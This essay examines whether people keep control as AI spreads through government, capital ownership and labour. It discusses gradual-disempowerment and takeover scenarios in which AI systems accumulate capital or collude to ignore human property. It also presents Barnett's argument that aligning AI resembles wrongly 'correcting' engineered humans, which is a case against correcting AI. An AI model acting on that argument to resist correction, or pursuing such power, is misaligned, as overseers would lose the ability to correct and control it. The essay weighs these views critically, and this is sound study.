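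In 2025, an engineer working for the Department of Government Efficiency, the Trump administration's cost-cutting team, wrote a program that used AI to pick out contracts that the US Department of Veterans Affairs might cancel. ProPublica, a non-profit newsroom, obtained the code and the results. The program had read only the first few pages of each contract, and it flagged more than 2,000 contracts. It valued some contracts at $34 million that were worth about $35,000. Veterans Affairs said that its staff reviewed contracts before cancelling any, and ProPublica confirmed that the department had cancelled at least two dozen of the flagged contracts. The engineer said that nobody should simply do what his code recommended.

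Reporters exposed those faults within about three months, much faster than in Australia, because they could have experts examine the code. But exposing the faults did not automatically restore a contract. American law generally allows the government to end a contract for its own convenience, and a company that objects can usually recover some costs but not win back the work. A veteran who used the service has even less to challenge.

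Medicare, the American health insurance programme for older people, began a trial in six states in January 2026 in which technology companies use AI to assess requests for certain treatments before Medicare pays for them. Only a qualified clinician may refuse a request. Doctors can resubmit a refused request as often as they like, and patients keep their usual rights of appeal. But the clinicians work for the companies, which earn a share of the money they save and so have a reason to want more refusals.

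An Australian case shows how much the correction of errors depends on outsiders who know the subject. In 2025 the consulting firm Deloitte, which had used an AI model for part of the work, gave the government a report on the computer system that penalises jobseekers who miss their obligations. The report cited academic works that did not exist and contained an invented quotation from the judgment in Amato's case, which had ended Robodebt. Christopher Rudge, a researcher at the University of Sydney, caught the errors because he knew the literature. Deloitte corrected the report within a few months and repaid part of its fee. If experts like Rudge came to rely on the same models, such errors would be more likely to go uncorrected.

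### Algocracy, and whether AI could increase control

In *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016), the philosopher John Danaher argues that relying on software to make public decisions would threaten their legitimacy even if the software stopped making errors and made excellent decisions. He uses "algocracy" for government in which algorithms structure and limit how people take part in public decisions. For a decision to be legitimate, he argues, the people who have to obey it must be able to take part in and understand the procedure behind it, and growing reliance on algorithms makes both harder.

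Danaher distinguishes hidden systems from opaque ones. A company may hide a program as a trade secret, in which case publishing the code would help. People could not follow an opaque program even with the code in front of them. He doubts that societies could or even should resist such systems altogether, because they are so useful. He also thinks that the ways of accommodating them, such as human reviewers or technology that improves people's understanding, would probably not be enough.

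Danaher's standard is hard for human governments to meet too. Few taxpayers understand tax law, and Dutch officials explained very little to the parents they ruined. But a tax official can usually give a reason that a court can test, and citizens can elect people who will change the law. Danaher's argument is strongest where software removes these checks, and much weaker where it drafts a decision that an official must defend in public.

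Kulveit and colleagues describe politicians who increasingly ask AI which laws to pass, how to write them and even what the existing law is. But Tom Davidson, who has also warned about AI-enabled coups, thinks this would be good if the AI were well aligned, and that it would be a mistake to withhold decisions from systems more competent and better motivated than people. A minister today may order hospitals to publish their waiting times and find four years later that half of them have not. If software carried out the order within a week, she would have more effective control than ministers have now.

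Kulveit replies by asking whom the government's AI would be aligned with. If it served the state as an institution, he argues, officials would come to approve whatever it recommended, much as Britain collects taxes in the name of a king who has no say in how it spends them. If it served particular people, such as a president, a republic could turn into a personal dictatorship. Davidson asks why those in office would not foresee this and adjust the AI's goals, and why a system loyal to the state would not pursue the state's official aims, including protecting its people. Others object to the comparison with monarchs because English kings knew they were losing power, as when Charles I was executed and James II was deposed.

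Davidson's argument is sound if the minister can find out whether her AI is well aligned. She could use other AI systems to check it, and honest ones would help a great deal, but she would have to choose them well, and political leaders have often preferred bad human advisers to good ones. His argument also concerns the minister's control rather than the citizens' control that Danaher discusses. Software that carried out every order within a week would make a minister more effective even if she answered to nobody.

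### Whether a good handover would be a loss

Some people accept that humanity would lose control but argue that this would not have to be bad. Matthew Barnett, an AI researcher and co-founder of Mechanize, a company that aims to automate work throughout the economy, distinguishes violent from peaceful disempowerment. In the peaceful kind, people's share of wealth, prestige and decision-making becomes very small, but they keep their property and legal rights and live alongside AI systems that also have rights.

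Barnett compares humanity to the landowning aristocracy during the Industrial Revolution. Aristocrats had dominated most earlier societies and lost that position within a century or two. Many grew richer anyway, because industry created new wealth instead of taking theirs. People might likewise live better in an economy they no longer dominated.

Barnett's moral argument is that a mind's material should not decide its rights. Parents accept that a child will grow up, become independent and perhaps powerful. If an AI had the mental capacities that justify a human adult's freedom, he sees no good reason to deny it freedom because it runs on silicon. He asks readers to imagine genetically engineered humans whom the law required to serve their parents' wishes, and whom doctors "corrected" if they formed wishes of their own. Most people would find this horrifying, and he thinks much alignment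 research proposes the same for AI. He accepts that caution is sensible for now, because people have long experience of children and none of advanced AI.

The moral argument depends on AI systems having minds that matter morally, which nobody has established. Barnett thinks advanced systems will probably have such minds, partly because consciousness seems widespread among animals and so probably does something useful. Even if he is right, his argument supports giving these systems a share of influence more clearly than it supports leaving people with almost none, just as parents who accept that their children will be free usually keep their own votes.

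The comparison with aristocrats is also selective. British landowners did fairly well, partly because they kept seats in parliament and could bargain over each reform. Russian landowners lost their estates in 1917, and many lost their lives. How well the losers in such a change live afterwards seems to depend on how much power they still have while it happens, and Barnett is willing to see that power shrink.

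Philosophers in the republican tradition, which dates back to ancient Rome and has nothing to do with the American party, object to losing control even if everyone stays comfortable. In *Republicanism* (1997), Philip Pettit argues that freedom means not living at another's mercy. A slave with a kind master may do as he pleases all day, but he is not free, because he can do so only as long as the master allows it. He has to watch the master's moods and stay in his favour. In a later book, Pettit gives the example of Nora in Ibsen's play *A Doll's House*, whose husband indulges nearly all her wishes but could stop whenever he chose.

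By this standard, people governed well by machines would still be unfree if they could not contest the machines' decisions or remove the machines from office. Asimov's Machines would fail this standard however kind their purposes. Barnett could reply that legal rights would protect people in his peaceful world, and that AI systems with freedoms of their own would have good reason to respect the law instead of fighting. But people would then have rights only while the systems found it worthwhile to respect them, which would leave people in the position of Pettit's slave. In Mohseni's model, mutual advantage stops protecting people once an AI can manage almost as well without them.

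The objection applies less clearly to a machine that cannot depart from its rules, because Pettit is concerned with a master who could change his mind. If engineers could build such a machine, people would not be exposed to arbitrary changes in how it treated them. They would live under something like a constitution that no one could amend. That would still be a loss of control by Chin and colleagues' definition, because people could not replace goals that had stopped being worth pursuing, but it is less obviously servitude.

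Someone could grant all of this and still prefer the handover. A parent whose child is dying of a disease that only the machines can cure may care very little about who holds power. Freedom in Pettit's sense is one good among several, and reasonable people will weigh it differently. The stronger reason to hesitate is that a society that wrongly surrenders control may never get another chance to decide, whereas one that wrongly keeps it can still hand it over next year, despite what it lost in the meantime. Waiting could do great harm, but the harm would have to be enormous to justify a step that nobody could take back.

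### The dispute of November 2026

In a lecture at Harvard in October 2026, OpenAI executive Dean Ball urged his audience to reject what he called the industry's "silent consensus" that machines will replace people as the driving force of society. He said people in the industry share this view because they think the outcome is inevitable, not because they think it is good, according to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026). In *Handing over humanity*, Teslo (2026) describes meeting a man with a similar view soon after moving to San Francisco. He worked at a large AI lab and expected a hopefully benevolent AI to rule humanity permanently. He did not want this outcome but preferred it to everybody dying.

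On 22 November Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that people should not accept a "handover" of society to AI. Three days later, *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026) reported that some Anthropic employees had come to agree that humanity will hand authority to superintelligent systems, and in many cases should, provided it can do so safely. The article also cited past remarks by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who said in February that society would want to turn "life-critical" decisions over to AI once it was much better at them. He has also said that people will want to stay in charge in many cases even if they make worse decisions. An Anthropic spokesperson responded that Amodei had often argued for human control and that the company trains its model, Claude, not to undermine human oversight.

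Amodei called it absurd to suggest that he wanted to surrender human free will. He wrote that advocates of autocracy have always promised faster and better decisions, and that the case against them "applies word for word" to government by AI (NDTV Profit, *Dario Amodei Calls 'Human Free Will' Claims About AI 'Absurd'*). In *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, Castro (2026) reports that Amodei said Mills's Axios report had confused AI that governs society with AI that completes a task, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. He also accused unnamed rivals of using phrases such as "human control and agency" for commercial and political positioning without substantially changing what they build. Axios stood by the report.

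Mills notes that people who favour more delegation often cite self-driving cars, because it seems irrational to keep driving once the machine is clearly safer. The example supports delegation well but hardly supports surrender, because a passenger still chooses the destination and can tell whether she has arrived, and a regulator can take the whole fleet off the road. The analogy does not apply to a system that chooses the destinations itself.

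Amodei's distinction between governing and completing a task is useful, but less clear in government than on the road. Calculating what a benefit claimant owes is a task, yet in Australia that task determined for several years what hundreds of thousands of people had to pay. A ministry could automate its calculations, inspections and replies to appeals one at a time without ever deciding to let a machine govern.

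OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had already taken the other side in public. He said earlier in November that offering a cure for cancer in exchange for "all agency and control and voice in the future" was a terrible sales pitch, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI*. On 30 November, he and the company's president, Greg Brockman, wrote in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* that keeping people in control is a reason to limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. This proposal is more substantial than a promise to keep humans in charge because it would restrict what OpenAI itself could build, though a company that observed such a limit alone would fall behind its competitors.

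The executives' stated positions are therefore similar, and all of them reject rule by machines. The blogger thezvi, in *Being Against Handoverism*, doubts that any of them knows how to avoid it. He thinks most AI companies consider a handover a bad solution but have no better one, and that every alternative he has seen, except not building superintelligence at all, is either worse or too unstable to last. Amodei most clearly wants limits on the use of AI to build more capable AI. He has said that Anthropic does not expect it to be safe for Claude to build successive frontier models without meaningful human supervision. According to The Straits Times, Anthropic stated in its filing for a stock market listing that each new version of Claude directly speeds up the development of the next, and that Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to the company's code in September.

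## Whether owning the machines keeps people in control

Many people think ownership answers the whole worry about replaced workers. Robots and programs are property, and what they produce belongs to their owners. If machines did all the work, the income would still go to people, who could spend it on whatever they wanted made. For example, if Anthropic lists its shares, a retired teacher will be able to buy a small part of a company whose software already writes most of its code, and she will own part of the profit without working there. Rob Wiblin, a podcast host, put this argument to David Duvenaud, one of Kulveit's co-authors, in August 2025. He said that if people own and operate all the AI systems, the surplus will flow back to people, who will be richer and in a sense more powerful than ever.

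The argument that ownership keeps people in control does not depend on anyone needing the owners. A landlord collects rent whether or not he works. Shareholders and retirees already direct a good deal of production without working, since shipyards build cruise ships when enough pensioners book cruises. A machine that can do a striker's job takes away his leverage but benefits its owner.

### What an owner gets to decide

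A robot's owner can keep what it earns, sell it, and decide how to use it when no law or contract settles the matter. *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership* (1986), by Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart, treats this last right as the core of ownership, because no contract can cover everything. Suppose a hospital rents fifty lifting robots under a contract that sets their hours and repairs but does not mention floods. If a flood cuts off a nursing home across town, the hospital can ask for ten of the robots to be sent there, but the company that owns them decides.

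The teacher has much less than this. The company owns the software, and her shares in the company give her a vote for directors and a dividend if the directors declare one. In *The Modern Corporation and Private Property* (1932), the lawyer Adolf Berle and the economist Gardiner Means showed how far income had already been separated from control. They classified the 200 largest American companies outside finance by who could choose the board. In 44% of them, no shareholder or group held enough shares to choose the board, and the managers in effect picked their own successors. The largest shareholder of the Pennsylvania Railroad, for example, owned about a third of one per cent of it.

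Small shareholders have little reason to challenge how a company is run. If better management would add 1% to the value of a $10 billion company, the total gain would be $100 million, but a teacher with $10,000 of shares would gain only $100, which is too little to justify spending a week reading the accounts.

Scattered shareholders can still act together when someone else studies the company for them. In 2021 Engine No. 1, an investment firm with about 0.02% of ExxonMobil, won three seats on its board because large pension and index funds voted with it. Founders can prevent this by keeping shares that carry extra votes, as Mark Zuckerberg does at Meta, where he owns roughly an eighth of the company but casts most of the votes.

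Shareholders could find it even harder to oversee companies run by programs, which would work faster than human managers and might be harder to follow. But a shareholder such as the teacher could have another program read the accounts at almost no cost. Whether shareholders ended up with more control or less would depend on how much of the company's information their own programs could access, and on whether other management was available to appoint.

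### The landed aristocracy

Beren Millidge, an AI researcher, thinks people could lose their economic dominance even if everyone respected their property. Like Barnett, he compares people to the landed aristocracy, but he focuses on why the landowners lost their dominance. They held most of the capital and controlled politics, so they seemed perfectly placed to profit from factories and railways. Duvenaud gives the same example and adds that the landowners could see what was happening and knew many of the entrepreneurs.

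Millidge argues that the main form of capital shifted from farmland to mills, mines and railways, which earned more and could expand much further. Owning farmland did not give people ownership of these newer assets. People who own houses and shops today may likewise own very little of whatever earns the most in an automated economy.

A cautious landowner would have struggled to buy a small share of every business, because most of the growth came from new firms that outsiders could not easily buy into. Many of these firms hardly needed outside money, because an owner could borrow enough for one mill and pay for the next out of its profits. Investors have the same problem now, since an index fund holds large listed companies but no fund holds every start-up.

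Landowners also failed to capture the value of new uses of their land. A farm's yield varied little and was common knowledge, so a landlord could set a rent that took nearly everything above the tenant's living. Say a field by a fast river earns a farmer £100 a year and rents for £95. A mill-owner who knows he can earn £1,000 there offers £120, the landlord accepts, and the mill-owner keeps £880. Millidge expects AI agents to build up their own capital in this way, because people will not know what the agents' opportunities are worth. The loss compounds, so if newcomers capture half of each round of growth, and each round is far larger than all earlier wealth, the original owners hold about 3% after five rounds.

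Millidge expects most people to live far better than they do now, even as their share of the economy shrinks towards nothing. To keep people from losing influence, he would stop anyone from creating AI systems that can copy themselves, support themselves and pursue long-term plans independently of people, but he would still allow agents that carry out limited tasks.

Landowners fared better than Millidge's account suggests. The historian W. D. Rubinstein found that more than half of Britain's richest men were still landowners until about 1880, a century after the first cotton mills. Some had coal under their land, and others owned land that London was expanding onto. The Grosvenors, who owned much of Mayfair and Belgravia, are still among the country's richest families. The steep decline came when cheap American grain cut farm rents and governments, from 1894, raised taxes on inherited estates.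 Millidge's critics are partly right that noble heirs stayed rich, but they tend to overlook the many families that sold their estates. The precedent is stronger evidence that landowners lost their dominance than that they lost their money, and some of the loss came through parliament rather than the market.

A second objection is that the aristocrats' real handicap was ignorance, which AI could remedy. Tom Davidson expects people to have AI systems invest for them, much as venture capital funds do for their clients today. If the systems were loyal and as able as any competitor, their clients would be like a landowner in 1800 who held a tenth of the country's capital and had a tenth of its engineers and mill-owners working faithfully for him. With their knowledge, he would have invested in the railways.

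This is a strong objection if people can get such advisers and act on the advice. American securities rules keep most people from investing directly in private companies, however good their adviser. The same rules would presumably restrict AI systems investing on their own account at least as much, so people who are already rich would gain the most.

### Ninety-nine units against one

Suppose people hold 99 units of capital, which grow by 5% a year, and machine-run entities hold one unit, which grows by 15%.

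| Year | People's holdings | Machine-run entities' holdings | People's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99 | 1 | 99% |
| 25 | 335 | 33 | 91% |
| 50 | 1,135 | 1,084 | 51% |
| 75 | 3,844 | 35,673 | 10% |
| 100 | 13,019 | 1,174,313 | 1% |

The two holdings become equal after about 51 years, when people's wealth has grown nearly twelvefold. For the first 25 years, hardly anyone would see a problem.

People in this example suffer a severe relative loss, but the table doesn't show an absolute one. Whether they suffered one would depend on what they needed to buy. If land prices rose in line with total wealth, someone with an average portfolio could buy about a ninetieth as much land in year 100 as at the start. A neighbour who already owned her house and fields would be safe, provided nobody could force her to sell them or tax her on the price the machines would pay for them.

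The result is very sensitive to the growth rates. If the machine-run entities grew by 6% instead of 15%, they would need about 485 years to catch up. The result also depends on machines being able to keep their earnings. When an ordinary company keeps its profits, its shareholders get richer, whether people or machines manage it. People who owned the fast-growing entities would therefore earn 15% too. Humans would fall behind only if the entities accumulated wealth that no human had a claim to. Davidson doubts that machines could save much even if the law allowed it, because competition among AI systems might push their pay down to the cost of running them.

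### Whether a machine can keep what it earns

No country currently treats an AI system as a legal person, meaning something that can own property, make contracts and go to court in its own name, as a company can. The money a trading program makes therefore belongs to the person or firm that runs it. In 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider making the most sophisticated robots "electronic persons", but the Commission never proposed it.

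Some American states have also tried to rule out legal personhood for AI. AI Frontiers' *It’s Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* lists four bans in force, in Idaho, North Dakota, Utah and Tennessee. Utah's law, *Utah HB 249 (Utah Legal Personhood Amendments)*, forbids government bodies from granting or recognising legal personhood for AI, bodies of water or astronomical objects. Oklahoma's House of Representatives passed a similar bill by 94 votes to 2 in March 2026, according to The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026). The article argues that such laws are premature and close the question permanently, but a later legislature could repeal them.

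The Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469* deals most directly with earnings. As introduced, the bill would bar AI systems from owning property and from serving as a company's officers, directors or managers. Anything an AI system generated would belong to the person responsible for developing, deploying or operating it. Under such a law, the machine-run entities in the example could not legally hold even one unit.

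A program can control property that people own. Delaware, where many American companies are registered, requires directors to be natural persons, but a director who signs whatever a program recommends meets that requirement. Software that holds the key to a cryptocurrency wallet can spend the money, whoever the legal owner is. The law professor Shawn Bayern has argued that someone could form a limited liability company, commit it to following a program's decisions, and then withdraw, leaving a company with no human member. Many states dissolve a company that stays without members for 90 days, and courts have not settled whether a company could be structured to avoid this.

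Other proposals would make AI-run companies legally identifiable. Delaware was proposing a new kind of legal entity, the "artificial intelligence company", and in July Fortune (2026) published an argument for it. According to the article, nobody can effectively prohibit autonomous systems from doing business, so the law should give each one an identity so that courts can hold it responsible and award damages against it.

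In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) propose a more detailed version, the algorithmic corporation or "A-corp", which humans own and AI systems run. It is meant to help when a swarm of short-lived copies of several programs causes harm and a court cannot tell which of them did it. Each A-corp would have a digital certificate, and a contract or payment would count as the A-corp's only if made with that certificate. Its human owners would be listed on a register and would give the certificate to an AI manager, which could then grant other programs narrower powers, such as permission to spend up to $100. The A-corp would pay for any damage it did out of its own assets, and its owners would normally risk only what they had invested. An AI manager that needed those assets for its goals would therefore have a reason to be careful, even if it did not care about the law.

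Wyoming and Tennessee already recognise companies whose members govern them through a consensus algorithm. Arbel and colleagues regard A-corps as a modest step beyond these companies. Tennessee also bans AI personhood.

The owners of an A-corp would be entitled to all its profits and could withdraw them and close the corporation. But Arbel and colleagues note that an owner might do better by letting the AI manager use some of the assets for its own ends, as a kind of salary. This would be a leak of the kind Millidge describes. Suppose people own everything at the start and all capital earns 15% a year. Owners reinvest 14 percentage points of that return and let their AI managers have the other one, which the managers also reinvest at 15%. The managers' holdings would equal the owners' after about 79 years, even though each owner had made a sensible bargain.

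Arbel and colleagues respond to the charge that A-corps would hasten gradual disempowerment by arguing that, without A-corps, the gains from automation may well go to the few companies that develop the technology. Governments could tax A-corps and give the money to people. Voters could also keep A-corps out of critical industries, or allow them to grow only if they had behaved well. This defence is reasonable, but it no longer depends on ownership and instead assumes that people would control the government that sets the taxes.

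### Which people own the machines

Even if the law kept every machine in human ownership, most people might own little of the machinery, because they own very little capital. The usual measure of inequality, the Gini coefficient, runs from 0, when everybody has the same amount, to 1, when one person has everything. Trammell and Patel's *Capital in the 22nd Century* puts it at 0.42 for American incomes before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and well over 0.9 for shares in listed companies. About a quarter of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own, and 42% owned no shares in 2022. The poorer half's assets are largely their homes, and a cheap house contributes nothing to making robots or chips.

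Ownership in the rest of the world is similarly concentrated or more so. The *World Inequality Report 2022* estimated that the richest tenth of adults owned 76% of the world's wealth and the poorest half 2%. If income came only from capital, ownership would protect the richest tenth very well but offer most of the poorest half almost nothing.

Philip Trammell, an economist, and Dwarkesh Patel, a podcaster, argue that full automation would make wealth much more unequal. Thomas Piketty's *Capital in the Twenty-First Century* (2013) claimed that wealth tends to concentrate because the rich save more and earn higher returns. Trammell and Patel think Piketty was wrong about the past. A worker gets little from a third hammer, so as the rich accumulated capital, each addition earned less and the workers who used it became more valuable. Capital's share of income in rich countries has stayed between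 20% and 40%.

Robots that can work without people would remove this correction. Additional robots would remain useful, and the share of income paid to their owners would rise towards 100%. Small differences between owners would then compound. Suppose one family has ten times as much wealth as another, earns 10% a year and reinvests all of it, while the poorer family earns 8% and spends half. After thirty years, the first family has about 54 times as much as the second. Poor families could no longer catch up by working or starting a business, nor could poor countries grow by putting their cheap labour to better use.

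Trammell and Patel expect the rich to keep earning higher returns partly because the best investments are private. Private firms' share of American corporate capital has risen from 8% in 2000 to 19%. Astral Codex Ten's *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World Than The End Of Capitalism* discusses a milder scenario, in which everyone has equally good AI advisers and so earns the same return. The gap between rich and poor would then stop widening but never narrow, because nobody could work their way up.

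The mechanism has some support even when automation is far from complete. *Uneven Growth* (Moll, Rachel and Restrepo, 2021) models an economy in which automation raises the return on wealth, so its benefits go to owners as well as skilled workers, while wages at the bottom are more likely to stagnate.

The economist Brian Albrecht doubts that labour's share of income will fall to nothing. *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (Albrecht, 2026) argues that this would require either machines that are perfect substitutes for people in every task or capital that grows without limit. Capital would grow without limit only if the return on one more machine, after wear and obsolescence, always stayed above the 3% to 5% that savers require to postpone spending. Rapid progress makes that harder because equipment becomes obsolete sooner. A $100,000 robot that earns $20,000 a year returns 10% if it loses $10,000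 of its value each year, but only 2% if a better model makes it lose $18,000. Capital's share might therefore settle at 60% or 70%. Albrecht adds that while production still depends on workers, a tax on capital would hurt them, because firms would buy fewer of the machines that make their work productive.

His warning about taxes during the transition is serious, but it is a weaker objection to Trammell and Patel's main claim, which is explicitly about what would happen once machines could do everything.

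In *Dos Capital*, the blogger Zvi accepts that the essay's conclusion follows from its premises, but thinks it takes for granted that people will keep owning most of the capital and that everyone will respect their claims to it. If AI systems could own capital, he argues, they would end up with all of it, and how people divided any remainder would hardly matter. He is also less troubled by inequality itself, since someone with a very large income, good health and a long life has little reason to mind that somebody else owns a galaxy. But he accepts that great wealth turns into political power, which is what matters for the question of control, because a few families could end up ruling everyone else.

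### Spreading the ownership

The obvious remedy is to give everyone some of the capital. Governments could do this through a state investment fund or a grant to each citizen.

Alaska has paid its residents a yearly dividend from an oil-financed fund since 1982, usually between $1,000 and $2,000 in recent years. Norway's much larger fund, also oil-financed, owns about 1.5% of the shares in the world's listed companies. In *Moore's Law for Everything* (2021), Sam Altman proposed an American fund for the age of AI. Large companies would hand over shares worth 2.5% of their value every year, landowners would pay 2.5% of the value of their land, and every adult would receive an equal part of the proceeds.

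The best-known scheme for individual grants is in *The Stakeholder Society* (1999), where the legal scholars Bruce Ackerman and Anne Alstott proposed giving each young American $80,000. The United States has since adopted a far smaller grant, under a 2025 law that puts $1,000 of government money into an investment account for each citizen born from 2025 to 2028. At a return of 7% a year, that would grow to about $3,400 by age 18. With about 3.6 million births a year, the government buys newborns less than 0.01% of the American stock market each year.

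Trammell and Patel favour a high, progressive tax on capital, with especially high taxes on large inheritances and perhaps a "baby bonus" for children who would inherit little. They would also make it easier for small savers to pool their money and for fast-growing firms to sell shares to the public. Their main worry is that capital would move abroad to avoid the tax. Suppose an investor has equal amounts in two countries, and when one raises its tax, she puts all her new investment in the other. At a 5% return, she needs most of a decade before she has twice as much in the low-tax country. At 100%, which might be possible with robots building robots, she needs less than a year. They conclude that such a tax would need international agreement, which would be harder to get than it is today because a country that attracted most of the world's robots could soon outgrow all the countries that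 wanted to punish it.

Grants of ownership also work only if the recipients keep them. In 1992 Russia gave every citizen a voucher to exchange for shares in state companies. Many people, short of money and unsure what the vouchers were worth, sold them for a few dollars or entrusted them to funds that collapsed. A small group of businessmen soon controlled much of Russian industry. A ban on selling would have prevented some of this, but it would also have taken away one of an owner's ordinary rights.

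The two approaches divide control differently, even if they pay out the same income. Citizens who hold their own shares have the votes, but each of them, like the retired teacher, has too small a stake to make voting worth the effort. A national fund has stakes large enough for directors to listen, but the managers or ministers who run it cast the votes. If one fund owned most of a country's machines, whoever appointed its board would have enormous power, and citizens would share in that power only through elections.

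### Who enforces the title

Owners keep their property because courts rule for them and officials enforce the rulings, by force if necessary. In 2003 the Russian government arrested Mikhail Khodorkovsky, the country's richest man and the main shareholder of its largest oil company, Yukos. It then presented Yukos with enormous tax bills, and a state company acquired most of the company's assets. In 2014 an arbitration tribunal in The Hague awarded the former majority shareholders $50 billion, which Russia had still not paid more than a decade later.

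Democracies can also change what citizens own together. In 2016 Alaska's governor, facing a budget deficit, vetoed about half of that year's dividend. A state senator and two former senators sued, but the state's supreme court ruled in 2017 that the dividend depended on the legislature's yearly budget like any other spending. Politicians could therefore legally reduce a payment that Alaskans had thought of as their share of the oil.

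Property has always depended on the state, so Davidson asks why that dependence should worry people more after automation. One answer is that people can now fall back on wages. A nurse who loses her savings can still earn a wage, but someone who lives entirely on dividends, in an economy with no use for her labour, has no other income if the state stops protecting them. Another is that governments now have reason to fear that seizing property will discourage people from working and building businesses, and that fear would weaken if machines did both.

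Trammell and Patel think people could keep enough power to defend their claims, because the ability to cause damage might remain widespread after the ability to do useful work had gone. They compare this to how people who stopped doing physical work could still stay fit by going to the gym. But they do not explain how a society could spread enough destructive power to make governments listen without also arming people who would use it.

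If AI systems became independent of any government, they might ignore human property law. Zvi quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who compares relying on that law to waving a handwritten claim of ownership at the sea. Arbel and colleagues are more hopeful about AI systems that own assets, because these would gain from trade and so have a reason to defend the legal order against systems that attacked it. But Zvi points out that they might agree to respect one another's property and take people's. Powerful groups have often done this to groups that could not defend their wealth.

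A billionaire might try to do without the state by guarding her factories with her own armed machines. A retired teacher who owned shares could not, because they would give her an income and a vote only while a government was willing to enforce her claim against people, companies and machines much stronger than she was.

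## Whether votes, laws and unions keep people in control

One reply to the fear of lost control is that people could use their institutions to keep it, starting with the vote. A retired teacher who depends on the government to enforce her claim to her shares has a vote, as do the many people who own no shares. If machines took decades to replace people, the public would see the change as it happened, and those who disliked it could take employers to court, bargain through unions, demand regulation and elect parties that promised to slow it. This reply depends on people acting in time and on their institutions still working when they do.

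### Whether people would resist

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, argues that Kulveit and colleagues describe a society sliding towards catastrophe with hardly any opposition. Their account relies on reinforcing feedback, in which each loss of influence makes the next more likely. Jedlička thinks it leaves out balancing feedback, in which a change provokes a response that limits it. People who are losing their livelihoods tend to organise, and he expects their resistance to redirect, delay or sometimes reverse the spread of AI.

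Jedlička describes several mechanisms that could have this effect. One is that people act on their interpretation of a technology, whether or not it is correct. If customers think a sound bank is about to fail, they withdraw their money and it does fail. Similarly, workers who blame AI for layoffs may organise against it even if the real cause was bad management. A bank run is reinforcing feedback, so it is an odd example for his purpose, but a prophecy can also defeat itself. If enough people believed they were about to lose control, they might prevent it. He uses "social singularity" for the point at which such expectations become strong enough to redirect AI, which may happen before the AI people fear exists.

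Mobilisation turns shared beliefs into organised action. Jedlička's examples include the Luddites, English textile workers who broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and the Hollywood writers who went on strike for 148 days in 2023. The writers won a contract under which studios cannot make them use AI. The Luddites lost after the government sent thousands of troops against them, made machine-breaking punishable by death and hanged seventeen men at York in January 1813.

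In the Swing riots of 1830, English farm labourers smashed threshing machines. The courts hanged nineteen people and transported about 500 to Australia, but many farmers gave up the machines for years. Toke Aidt and Raphaël Franck, in *Democratization under the Threat of Revolution* (2015), found that places close to the riots were more likely to elect candidates in 1831 who favoured extending the vote, which Parliament did a year later. Unrest over machines may therefore have helped to win political rights, but in a country where farmers still needed labourers and the government still needed human soldiers.

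Two further mechanisms are less certain to help the public keep control. The first is lock-in, where an early choice becomes hard to reverse because people build on it. British railways used rival track widths until an act of 1846 set one for new lines, and most of the world's railways use that width today. A law requiring human judges might last for the same reason, if courts and universities organised themselves around it. But a hospital designed for machines, with no wards where human nurses could work, would be just as hard to change back.

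Adoption will also be uneven, because countries have different institutions. Jedlička contrasts the European Union's stricter laws and China's binding rules with the mostly voluntary American approach, and doubts that one kind of disempowerment would spread worldwide. A country that kept its human nurses could later send teachers to one that had not. But Kulveit and colleagues warn that the most powerful economies might be the ones where people had the least influence. Competition has already put pressure on Europe's rules. The EU's AI Act of 2024 requires companies to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover. In November 2025, before those rules applied, the European Commission proposed delaying them, partly because of complaints that they would hold European firms back.

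Jedlička makes a good case that the decline would not be smooth, but he does not estimate how often resistance would succeed. He accepts that a government may suppress a revolt and come out stronger. He also expects some people to defend AI, including employees of AI companies and people who have grown attached to AI companions.

### Dockworkers, car workers and dismissed employees

In October 2024 tens of thousands of American dockworkers closed the container ports of the East and Gulf coasts for three days. They went back to work after employers offered a 62% pay rise over six years, but the two sides had not agreed which machines the ports could use. They reached an agreement on that in January 2025, a week before the union's deadline for another strike.

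According to Labor Notes' *Longshore Deal Secures New Automation Language and Big Pay Bump*, the ports may not install equipment that is "devoid of human interaction". They can introduce new technology only if the union agrees or, failing that, an arbitrator approves it. They must also add one job for each semi-automated crane. Supply Chain Dive (2025) reports that employers must also involve the union much earlier, before they buy equipment or software. Nearly 99% of the members who voted approved the contract, which runs until 30 September 2030.

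The workers' contract keeps out full automation and requires one new job for each semi-automated crane added. At a semi-automated terminal in New Jersey, each worker can lift containers with several cranes by video link, whereas an ordinary crane needs at least one operator. The jobs added there under the contract will be in maintenance. The Port of Virginia plans to buy 36 more semi-automated cranes, which would add 36 jobs under the new rule, fewer than 36 ordinary cranes would need.

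The dockworkers got these terms because trade could not move without them. Labor Notes reports that employers want automated equipment partly to weaken strikes. Even a very small group can have this kind of leverage. In November 2026 about 250 unarmed guards nearly went on strike at Los Angeles and Long Beach, in a dispute that was not about automation. They made up only 2% of their union's workforce at the two ports, but thousands of dockworkers and clerks would probably have refused to cross their picket line, according to Los Angeles Times' *Los Angeles, Long Beach port workers avoid strike with last-minute deal* (2026). Automated cranes, unlike these workers, would have kept working through a strike. The guards got a tentative deal on the day their contract was due to expire.

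Geography protects dockworkers too. The employers complain that American ports are falling behind more automated ones in Rotterdam, Dubai and Singapore (Fortune, 2025). But a ship carrying goods to New York cannot unload them in Rotterdam, so its owner can avoid the union's terms only by using another North American port.

The contract has already proved hard to enforce. The union sued the Virginia Port Authority in August 2025, after the authority's operating company installed automated cranes at Norfolk without consulting the union. The authority argued that the contract did not bind it, because the operating company was the employer. Chirls reports in *Court dismisses longshore union lawsuit against Virginia ports over automation* that a federal judge dismissed the case, mostly on technical grounds, and left the union free to refile.

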